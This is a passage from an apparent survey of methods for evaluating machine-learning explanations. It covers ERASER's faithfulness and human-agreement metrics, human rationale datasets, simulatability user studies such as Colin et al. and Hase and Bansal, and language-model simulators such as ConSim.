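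ERASER has two scores for agreement with people. One works on spans, meaning unbroken runs of words. For a span $A$ from the explanation and a span $B$ from the human key, the overlap is

$$\text{IOU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either. A span counts as a match if this "intersection over union" exceeds 0.5. Precision $P$ is the share of the explanation's spans that match, recall $R$ is the share of the human spans that the explanation finds, and

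$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

combines them. Token-level F1 applies the same formula to single words.

Two further scores concern faithfulness and make no use of the human key. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

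where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the highlighted words deleted. If those words mattered, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they were enough on their own, the model should stay confident when it sees nothing else, so *low* sufficiency is good, despite the name.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot drags badly, the acting is wooden and the ending is lazy. Directed by Harmon." a 0.95 probability of being negative. An annotator has marked nine words as evidence: "plot drags badly", "acting is wooden" and "ending is lazy". The explanation highlights eight words, "plot drags badly", "acting is wooden and" and "lazy", seven of which the annotator marked. Token precision is 7/8, recall is 7/9 and F1 is 0.82. The three span overlaps are 1, 0.75 and 0.33, so two of the three spans match and the span-based F1 is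 0.67. The explanation's token F1 is close to that of individual annotators of the real film reviews, who averaged 0.80 against the majority's markings.

Now suppose the training data contained many bad reviews of Harmon's films and the classifier mostly relies on the name. Its confidence is 0.92 without the highlighted words, which is almost unchanged, and drops to 0.55 with only those words. The table compares this explanation with one that highlights the name alone.

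| Highlighted words | Token F1 | Span F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plot drags badly", "acting is wooden and", "lazy" | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 |
| "Harmon" | 0 | 0 | 0.95 − 0.57 = 0.38 | 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04 |

Many explanation methods score every word but don't set a cutoff for which words count as evidence. For these methods, ERASER measures agreement with the human-marked evidence by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is highest when all the words that people marked rank above the rest. To measure faithfulness, ERASER takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averages the results.

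### How the first explanation methods scored

DeYoung and colleagues trained one such classifier per dataset and explained it in three ways, so any difference in the scores comes from the explanations. Attention uses the weights with which the network itself combines the words. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's internal representation. The third method is LIME. A random ranking gave the baseline. These are the results for film reviews:

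| Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On film reviews, the method that best matched the human-marked evidence had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three. LIME did better than attention on both faithfulness scores in all seven datasets, but attention matched the human-marked evidence better in five of them. On CoS-E, even the random ranking matched it better than LIME did (0.594 against 0.544).

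LIME's lead should be discounted somewhat because LIME computes its weights by deleting words, and the faithfulness scores also rely on deleting words. Deletion also leaves broken text unlike the classifier's training data, so a drop in confidence may partly reflect the broken text. DeYoung and colleagues did not present their scores as definitive, and they called their public ranking a "results board" because they did not want to privilege any one metric.

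They also tested models with two modules, where the first selects some of the text and the second makes a prediction from that selection alone. On FEVER, a version built from two copies of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, reached a token F1 of 0.81. People scored 0.87, though on only 24 documents. The same design scored 0.15 on film reviews, at least partly because it could select only whole sentences and people had marked phrases. A different two-part model, trained on film reviews without human markings, scored 0.92 at classifying the reviews and 0.01 on span agreement.

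DeYoung and colleagues reported no faithfulness scores for the two-part models. They regarded these models as faithful by construction because the second module receives only the words the first one selects. This holds for the second module, but it does not explain why the first module selected those words. The first module could predict the answer from "Harmon" and then pass on a few phrases that fit it.

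### The case against the human key as a test of faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argue mainly against using people to judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. People need an explanation because they do not already know this, so they cannot recognise a faithful explanation or write one in advance. They can mark the evidence the model *should* have used, but comparing an explanation with that evidence measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should verify claims that a model is "inherently interpretable".

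The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. If the classifier had labeled the Harmon review positive, a faithful explanation would have to show the text that led to that label. The human key lists the evidence for "negative", so the explanation would score badly even though it was faithful.

Measuring how well people perform with an explanation does not show whether it accurately describes what the model did, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would follow the model more often when it was right and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

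This argument seems right about people as *judges* of faithfulness, but people can still help evaluate explanations in other ways. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves include Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulatability test among the existing methods, and it does not require anyone to say whether an explanation is good. Researchers can also build a flaw into a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow, so they know part of the right explanation beforehand.

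Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must leave something out. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. ERASER's deletion scores do measure degrees of faithfulness, but they come with no threshold for "faithful enough".

### What agreement with people is still good for

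The Harmon review also shows why the human key is worth keeping. The explanation that highlights only "Harmon" does well on both deletion scores but has no overlap with the key. Together, these results show that the classifier is right for a bad reason. Both are needed, because the deletion scores do not measure whether a director's name is a sound reason, and a complete mismatch with the key could also come from a bad explanation of a good classifier. It therefore makes sense to check faithfulness first, and then use agreement with the human key to evaluate the model rather than the explanation.

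A person still needs to examine each mismatch. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites Das and colleagues, who compared human attention with that of models that answer questions about pictures and suggest that the models do not attend to the same regions as people. Where the two differ, the model may be using spurious features, or it may be using sound evidence that people did not need because they had already found enough.

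Agreement with human-marked evidence is also somewhat relevant to understandability. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, cite two user studies which concluded that explanations that conflict with people's expectations may reduce their trust in a system and their reliance on it. But overlap with an answer key measures understandability only indirectly, because readers may easily understand a reason they would not have given themselves. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) cites a study by Nguyen in which people's evaluations of explanations correlated only moderately with automatic metrics.

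### Human attention masks for images

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, built a similar answer key for images. Ten people used a tablet and stylus to outline, in each of 100 photographs, the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. Adding up the ten outlines gives a weighted mask, in which areas circled by more people count for more. Mohseni and Ragan also considered asking people for feedback on finished explanations, but this would have tied the results to those particular explanations, and seeing them might have biased the reviewers.

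Mohseni and Ragan used the masks to grade LIME's explanations of Google's Inception network. Precision was 0.39 and recall 0.58, so well over half of what LIME highlighted lay outside the areas people had chosen. In one picture of a cat, two of the patches LIME highlighted were not on the cat. They took this as a weakness in the explanations, but the scores could be low either because LIME was wrong about the network or because the network was using the background. In the husky experiment, LIME correctly pointed to the snow and would have scored very poorly on this test for doing so.

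The 2021 version acknowledges that the benchmark assumes explanations are faithful and does not measure whether they are. It is also much larger, with 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, each marked by ten Mechanical Turk workers. The score is the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the saliency map and the human mask, which avoids choosing a cutoff for what counts as highlighted. Mohseni and colleagues report that the layered masks worked better as a key than plain outlines of the object, which give a cat's face and its back equal weight. They also found that people who rated explanations directly were biased towards certain kinds of error and styles of display, which supports using a key that people produce before they see any explanation.

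Mohseni and colleagues trimmed every human mask to the exact outline of the object to correct for annotators' shaky hands. This also removed any background that an annotator had circled on purpose, so the answer key would omit, for example, water that someone thought helped identify a ship.

### When annotators disagree

The high agreement figures for three of the ERASER datasets are inflated because each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own markings. The medical trials have no agreement figure because only one professional marked each report, though DeYoung and colleagues expected such experts to agree.

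Expertise alone does not guarantee that annotators will agree on a single answer key. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two specialists in European human rights law marked the passages that bore on the outcome of a case. Their agreement across 76 pairs of a case and a legal article was low enough that the researchers turned to classifying the sources of disagreement, though medicine may be different.

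How well annotators agree on the evidence depends partly on the text. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), annotators marked the words in short biographies that revealed a person's profession. They agreed most on dentists and least on physicians, whose biographies often lack telltale keywords. The wording of the question also affected how much they marked. When asked why someone was, say, a surgeon *and not a physician*, they marked four words on average, compared with eight when the question named only one profession. An explanation method that always highlights eight words would have lower precision against the shorter key, without any change in the method or the model.

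Annotators from different demographic groups can also disagree about which words count as evidence. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) compared the words marked by six demographic groups, using only items whose labels the groups agreed on. White annotators' markings were on average closer to everyone else's, while younger Black annotators' markings were further away, especially on sentiment. A majority vote would probably drop some of the words that only younger Black annotators had marked, and a model that used those words would then seem to rely on worse evidence.

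When several people mark the same text, their markings have to be merged into one answer key. *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, by Tsukamoto and Li, studies how different ways of merging them affect a classifier's accuracy and explainability. *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, by Sen, Samory and colleagues, examines which users and uses make overlap with human markings a suitable test. A single score against a single key doesn't show how the markings were merged or which users and uses the test is meant for. Publishing the separate markings and reporting how well a typical annotator scores against the others would at least let readers judge how good a token F1 of 0.6 is.

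### Recording the steps of an argument

Highlights also leave out how the marked words lead to the answer. *Rationale Trees* (Tocchetti, Yang and Brambilla, 2023) proposed a format for recording this. Its basic unit is a "mapping", which consists of two pieces of text and a label for the relation between them. A mapping might link a phrase in a claim to the sentence that refutes it, with the label "refute". For film reviews, a phrase and a sentiment are enough, because the second text would only repeat the label. The mappings form a tree in which each branch must use a narrower piece of text than the one above it. In the Harmon review, the root connects the whole text with "negative". The next level contains "the acting is wooden" and the other two phrases, and "wooden" is a branch of "the acting is wooden". A separate kind of mapping records what a pronoun refers to.

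Tocchetti, Naldi and Brambilla (2025), in *Web-Based Human-centred Explainability of NLP Tasks With Rationale Mapping Theory*, then collected 1,495 such trees from 151 people at their institution. The trees covered 60 texts, a third each for sentiment, summarization and question answering. Software merged each text's trees into one and recorded how often each mapping occurred, so a reader can hide the rare mappings and still see that people differed.

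Collecting the extra detail takes time and effort. Participants took five minutes to make a tree for a film review, about as long as ERASER's annotators needed to highlight a review several times longer, and 14 minutes to make one for a summary. They rated the web application's usability at 65.7 out of 100, slightly below average, and its workload as high. Tocchetti and colleagues did not test whether the trees help anyone understand a model. The trees also may not closely follow how people think, since the application led everyone from sentences to phrases to words.

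Grading is another difficulty, because LIME and attention score words and don't produce steps to compare with a tree. Trees suit models that write out their reasoning. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to produce trees that lead from known facts through intermediate conclusions to an answer. Given the relevant sentences, the model got 35% of the trees completely right. Even a perfect tree would only match how a person argued for the answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection would still apply.

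### Human rationales and those of language models

Since 2025, several projects have compared human rationales with ones written by language models. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) converted the reasons given for scores from 1 to 6 into lists of numbers and measured how similar they were in meaning. Models whose scores were closer to the human rater's, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to give reasons more similar to the rater's. This kind of measure is better at showing that two texts discuss the same things than that they draw the same inference.

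*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) sorted the reasons given for ethical judgments into categories. Claude and Gemini matched the majority human verdict about equally often, but Gemini's moral reasons were considerably further from the human annotators' than Claude's were. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

People also find it harder to check a model's reasons than its answers. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators predicted a feature of various languages from evidence about their grammar, then judged whether written rationales by Llama-3.1-70B (2024) contradicted that evidence. They agreed almost perfectly on the predictions (κ = 0.89) but only moderately on which rationales contained contradictions (κ = 0.42). On average, they found contradictions in 21% of the rationales.

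Some researchers now let a language model write the answer key as well. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rationales from language models generally worked better than human ones as prompt examples for Claude models. That supports using them as examples, but they still don't record what people consider good evidence. For two of the three datasets in *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model wrote the reference rationales, and two people verified a subset of them. This is much cheaper than paying a doctor for half an hour per article. But the checkers see a finished rationale before forming their own, so, as with model-written labels for images, it would be safer to have people mark a sample of the texts from scratch.

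## Testing whether explanations help people predict an image classifier

Comparing an explanation with human-marked evidence shows whether it agrees with people, but not whether it helps anyone learn about the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured this learning directly, as simulatability. They let people study an image classifier's answers alongside saliency maps, then asked them to predict its answers for new pictures without the maps. The study appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022.

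### How the test works

In each of three rounds, participants studied a new set of five pictures, each with the classifier's label and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then guessed the classifier's label for seven more pictures, shown without maps. The five examples stayed available while they guessed so the test did not depend on memory.

Each of the three picture sets had eight groups of about 30 people, and nobody belonged to more than one group. Six groups saw maps from six different attribution methods. A baseline group saw the pictures and labels with no maps. A control group saw maps of what stands out visually in a picture, computed without using the classifier. This controlled for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people look more carefully.

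The score, Utility-K, divides the accuracy of people who had explanations by the accuracy of people who did not:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for a test picture $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the guess of a participant who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the guess of a baseline participant who has studied $K$ examples without explanations. The formula does not use the true label, so if the classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the correct guess is "wolf".

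After five examples of huskies and wolves, participants with Grad-CAM maps correctly guessed 77.6% of the classifier's labels, or about 5.4 out of seven test pictures. Baseline participants correctly guessed 55.7%, or about 3.9 pictures. Utility-5 is the ratio of these percentages, 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39, where a score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The ratio is 1.29 after ten examples and 1.34 after 15. The overall Utility score is the average of the three ratios, also 1.34.

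Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, or a test question that repeated an example still on the screen. They analysed the remaining 723.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first picture set recreated the husky-and-wolf experiment, with a classifier that relied on the background. The classifier misclassified half of the pictures, so someone who named the correct animal each time would match its answers only half the time. The second set contained leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues chose families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, which left finer clues such as the veins and the leaf's edge. The third set contained kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled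 photographs. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, often confuses the two, and half of its answers in the test were again wrong.

The table gives the overall Utility scores, with significant improvements over the baseline in bold. Colin and colleagues call the "plain gradients" method Saliency.

| Method | How it scores the picture | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights the feature maps of a late layer | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
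| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the class score | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages plain gradients over many noisy copies of the picture | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank picture to the real one | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | Measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
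| Gradient × Input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | Marks what stands out visually and ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Explanations helped most with the huskies, where Grad-CAM led to more than four extra correct guesses out of 21. The best methods led to about two extra correct guesses with the leaves, and no method beat the baseline with the foxes.

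No method was best on every dataset. Plain gradients tied for last place on the huskies and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that how well a method does depends on the size of the feature the classifier uses. A plain gradient map is speckled, so a field of snow appears as scattered dots that are hard to interpret, while a thin vein is still visible. Grad-CAM and Occlusion have the opposite weakness, since their maps are too coarse to pick out a vein.

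They also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the control group did slightly better than the baseline on the leaf images.

### Why the maps did not help with foxes

The fox maps do not seem to have been too complicated to read, which was one possible explanation for the fox results. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful with the huskies, but the fox maps were no more complex than the rest.

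They think the more likely cause is that a saliency map shows *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is, the ambiguity that Deep Reveal's labels were meant to resolve. This matters little when one class has snow behind it and the other has grass, but it matters a lot when the highlighted parts look nearly the same in both classes. To check, they cut out the highlighted patches and compared them across classes using LPIPS, a computed measure that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The fox patches were more alike (0.38 to 0.41, where higher means more similar) than the husky and wolf patches (0.24 to 0.31). Across all methods and picture sets, the maps were less useful where the patches were more alike.

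Integrated Gradients was an exception on the leaves. The patches it chose were as similar across the two plant families as any of the fox patches, yet it significantly helped people predict the leaf classifier. With only three picture sets, any other difference between the fox pictures and the other two sets could also produce a similar correlation.

If saliency maps fall short because they lack the "what," explanations that use concepts should do better. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which 50 people had to say whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. Their answers were right only 52% of the time with saliency maps, but almost always right with concept scores from TCAV. The caption and the object were in different places, though, so a map that shows "where" should have been enough. This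 suggests that people find saliency maps hard to read even when the maps contain the right kind of information.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the Colin procedure with concept explanations in *VisionLogic*. Their method finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the image until each feature switches off. The parts that had to be blurred become the explanation. They compared it with ACE and CRAFT, two established methods for discovering concepts automatically, and replaced the leaf images with images of otters and beavers. Of the 531 people they recruited, 465 passed the screening.

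| Utility | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition on the huskies. On the otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that it differed significantly from ACE and CRAFT, but they don't mention a significant difference from the baseline. No method beat the baseline on the foxes, so explanations failed there again, even when they described the model with concepts.

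The two fox results may still have different causes. In the Colin study, baseline participants correctly predicted about 60% of the classifier's answers. In the new study, they correctly predicted about 86%, which left little room for explanations to help, since even a participant who made no mistakes would reach a Utility of only 1.17. The husky results are easier to interpret, and they are discouraging for ACE and CRAFT because simple Grad-CAM maps had already helped people find flaws like this background bias.

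### Forward and counterfactual simulation with text and tables

Colin and colleagues improved on a design from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested explanations of two classifiers that don't use images. One predicted whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses.

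Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, as in the Colin study. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version. In one example, the classifier labeled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers". LIME's explanation of the original gave most of the positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which were also in the edited version, so a reader could work out that the label would probably stay the same, as it did. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a harder version in which people make the edit themselves, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses it, asking people to change one attribute so that the model's answer flips.

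Both tests fail if the explanation reveals the model's answer. LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it during a forward test can just read off the answer. Colin and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which an attribution method's maps encode only the predicted class. People would score perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. To avoid revealing the answer, Hase and Bansal explained one set of examples and tested people on another. In the counterfactual test, they explained only the original input, and half the edits changed the model's answer, so knowing the original answer didn't help.

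Some newer studies still let participants see the explanation during the test. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a text classifier's output while looking at how much each concept had contributed to each class. A high score could simply mean that people can tell which class had the larger total contribution.

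Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely. Prototype is a model that classifies an input by its similarity to known cases and shows the closest one. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction changes. Composite combines all of these. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people received explanations. The first two columns of numbers split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

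| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in a table of 20 comparisons. The margins of error run from 8 to 13 points, so several of the other methods could still help a little, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

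Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data but did not clearly improve predictions for either. Ratings like those readers gave Deep Reveal's labelled charts are therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test.

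Colin and colleagues criticise this design for testing the same people twice, always first without explanations and then with them, because some of the improvement could come from practice. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still uses the two-phase version, applying it to the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

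### Revealing a picture piece by piece

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, adapted Peek-a-boom, a game with a purpose in which one player (Boom) uncovers small parts of a picture and the other (Peek) tries to name what is in it. They replaced Boom with a saliency method. The worker first sees the 5% of pixels that the method ranks highest, then chooses from a list of labels or clicks "I don't know". After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more pixels appear in order of importance. A method scores well if people recognise the object early.

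About 3,200 crowd workers played with pictures of 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the picture revealed, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 |

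These scores measure how well people recognise the object, because answers are marked against what the picture contains rather than what the classifier predicted. If a classifier identified aeroplanes by the sky behind them (Lu and colleagues give a similar example), a faithful map would uncover the sky first and score badly, just as LIME's patches of snow would have done against human attention masks. A program that uncovered the most prominent object without using any information about the classifier would score very well.

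Grad-CAM has another advantage in the game because it works on a coarse grid and so uncovers connected areas, while gradient methods uncover scattered dots and outlines. People recognise a dog more easily from a solid patch of face than from the same number of pixels spread across the picture. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) used a similar task, in which 43 people named objects from masked pictures. It showed the same amount of the picture for every method, which makes the comparison fairer, but participants still named the object rather than predicting the classifier's output.

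### Do automatic metrics predict usefulness?

Researchers usually choose between explanation methods using automatic faithfulness metrics, so it matters whether a better score means a more useful explanation. Colin and colleagues compared their Utility scores with the Deletion metric, which works like ERASER's comprehensiveness score but removes pixels instead of words. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the least useful methods on the huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this metric. Two other faithfulness metrics predicted Utility no better.

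Lu and colleagues got a similar result with a different measure of human benefit. Of the metrics they compared, the one that removes the top-ranked pixels and tests the classifier again agreed least with the crowd's ranking of methods. Grad-CAM, first in the crowd's ranking, came last on food and second to last on animals under this metric. The metric closest to the crowd's ranking kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others, which is nearly the Peek-a-boom task with the classifier as the player. Lu and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as ground truth for judging the metrics. But the crowd was recognising objects, so a metric that disagrees with its ranking isn't necessarily a bad measure of faithfulness.

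These studies don't show that faithfulness is unimportant to people, because the methods also differed in how their maps looked, and a clear but slightly inaccurate map might help people more than an accurate but speckled one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy of the explanation. They showed 200 people line charts with random ups and downs, plus one added feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. A coloured band marked the part of the chart that supposedly determined an AI's answer. The answers actually came from the peak-or-valley rule, not an AI, so the correct explanation was known exactly. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the band so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added feature.

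The band stayed visible during the test, but its position was unrelated to the class, so participants still had to look at the curve inside it. After 20 practice charts with feedback, they predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap of the band with the feature | Correct predictions (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, and it did not fall meaningfully further at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. So faithfulness affects what people can predict, but perhaps only when it crosses some threshold. That could help explain why Colin and colleagues found no useful correlation. If two methods differ only slightly in faithfulness, or are both too inaccurate to help, how their maps look may matter more. The metrics may also measure faithfulness badly. The chart experiment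 can't settle this because it used none of the deletion metrics.

Baer and colleagues also review two image studies in which automatic metrics did not match results from people. Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between the metrics and how well people and a classifier performed together. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map and found that the best one depended on whether they used automatic metrics, people's ratings or people's performance to judge. The evidence is fairly consistent that a higher score on a current metric does not show that an explanation will help people.

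### Objections to prediction tests

A participant can predict a classifier's answers well by learning the task instead of the model. Someone who learns to tell two plant families apart will match an accurate leaf classifier most of the time without knowing how it works. Maps that highlight veins might teach participants this difference, and any resulting improvement over the baseline would be mistaken for understanding of the classifier. Showing equal numbers of right and wrong classifier answers prevents this. Colin and colleagues did so for the two animal tasks, but it is unclear whether they did for the leaves, since their main text mentions balancing only for the animals and their appendix describes it as general. Reporting participants' accuracy separately for the pictures the classifier got wrong would help resolve this.

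But balancing makes the test less like ordinary use. A classifier that is wrong half the time in the experiment may be right 95% of the time elsewhere. The test is better suited to people who audit a model for errors than to those who rely on it every day. It also reduces the choice to two classes and gives people at most 15 examples. Baer and colleagues accept that success at such a task may not carry over to real decisions, but they argue that it is a minimal requirement. They reason that an explanation that cannot help people predict a model under these simple conditions is unlikely to help them make decisions with it.

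Even correct predictions may not show understanding. In the chart experiment, Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the pattern the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations named it, and some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern. They may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have used a different rule that usually gave the same answer. Asking for both a prediction and a description, as Baer and colleagues did, reveals this discrepancy and takes almost no extra work.

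The effects are also modest. In the Colin study, the choice of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's scores on the huskies and 4% on the leaves. Geng and colleagues point out that many participants score close to 100%, which skews the results, and that earlier work with this design used tests that assume a bell-shaped distribution without reporting whether the scores fit one. They used rank-based tests instead. Colin and colleagues released their data, so anyone could reanalyse it in the same way.

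Testing explanations on people can be inexpensive when the participants do not need to be experts. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method on one picture set costs about $50. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers for each combination of picture and method, but found almost the same ranking with an average of one. Experts cost much more, so it may be worth screening explanations before testing them on experts. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) does this screening with algorithms trained to perform the prediction task in place of people, and compares their results with those of Hase and Bansal's undergraduates. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that more recent projects use a language model in place of the participant.

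## Replacing human participants with language models

Colin and colleagues needed more than a thousand people to compare six attribution methods on three image datasets. Comparing many methods across many models and datasets would take more participants than most research groups can pay for. Some researchers therefore use a language model as the simulator instead of a person, an approach called automated simulatability. The language model receives a classifier's answers along with explanations, then predicts the classifier's answers to new inputs.

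In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of human participants to compare concept explanations of text classifiers. They ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation method and prompt for about $7. They present the simulator as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth funding, and cite De Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that language models' results correlated highly with people's. But they tested no people and acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently.

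### What the simulator sees in ConSim

One of the ConSim classifiers assigns a short biography to one of ten professions. Just before it produces its output, it represents the biography as a long list of numbers. An extraction method looks for recurring patterns in these lists across many texts, and each pattern becomes a concept. The patterns have no names, so the software describes each one by the five words that activate it most strongly. Some descriptions are easy to understand, such as "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel", but others are obscure, such as "faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london".

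The fullest version of the prompt has three parts. The first describes the task, names the classes and gives a global explanation that lists the important concepts for each class. The second contains 20 biographies with the classifier's answers and a local explanation of which concepts contributed to each answer. The third contains 20 new biographies for which the simulator has to predict the classifier's answers, without explanations because these could reveal the answers. The prompt marks each concept's importance with one of four signs, from "--" for strong evidence against a class to "++" for strong evidence in favour, because signs worked better than numbers in early trials.

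The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's answers. Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. They compared each prompt with a baseline without explanations, and they repeated the tests with the class names replaced by labels such as "Class_0".

### Ranking explanation methods by votes

An accuracy of 0.6 means more with ten professions than with positive and negative film reviews, so averaging scores across datasets would be misleading. Poché and colleagues used Copeland's method, a voting system, instead. Each experimental setting counts as a voter that ranks the explanation methods by accuracy. For every pair of methods, they calculated how often each one did better, with a tie counting as half a win. A method's final rank depends on how many of the others it beats or ties head to head. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator,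 the order was:

| Rank | Method | How it finds concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Rebuilds each list of numbers by adding concepts together, never subtracting |
| 2 (tie) | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Trains a small neural network to rebuild each list from a few active concepts |
| 2 (tie) | Independent component analysis (ICA) | Looks for patterns that vary independently of one another |
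| 4 | Single neurons | Treats each number in the list as a concept |
| 5 | No explanation | – |
| 6 | Principal component analysis (PCA) | Finds the patterns that account for the most variation between texts |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Works much like PCA but does not first centre the numbers on zero |

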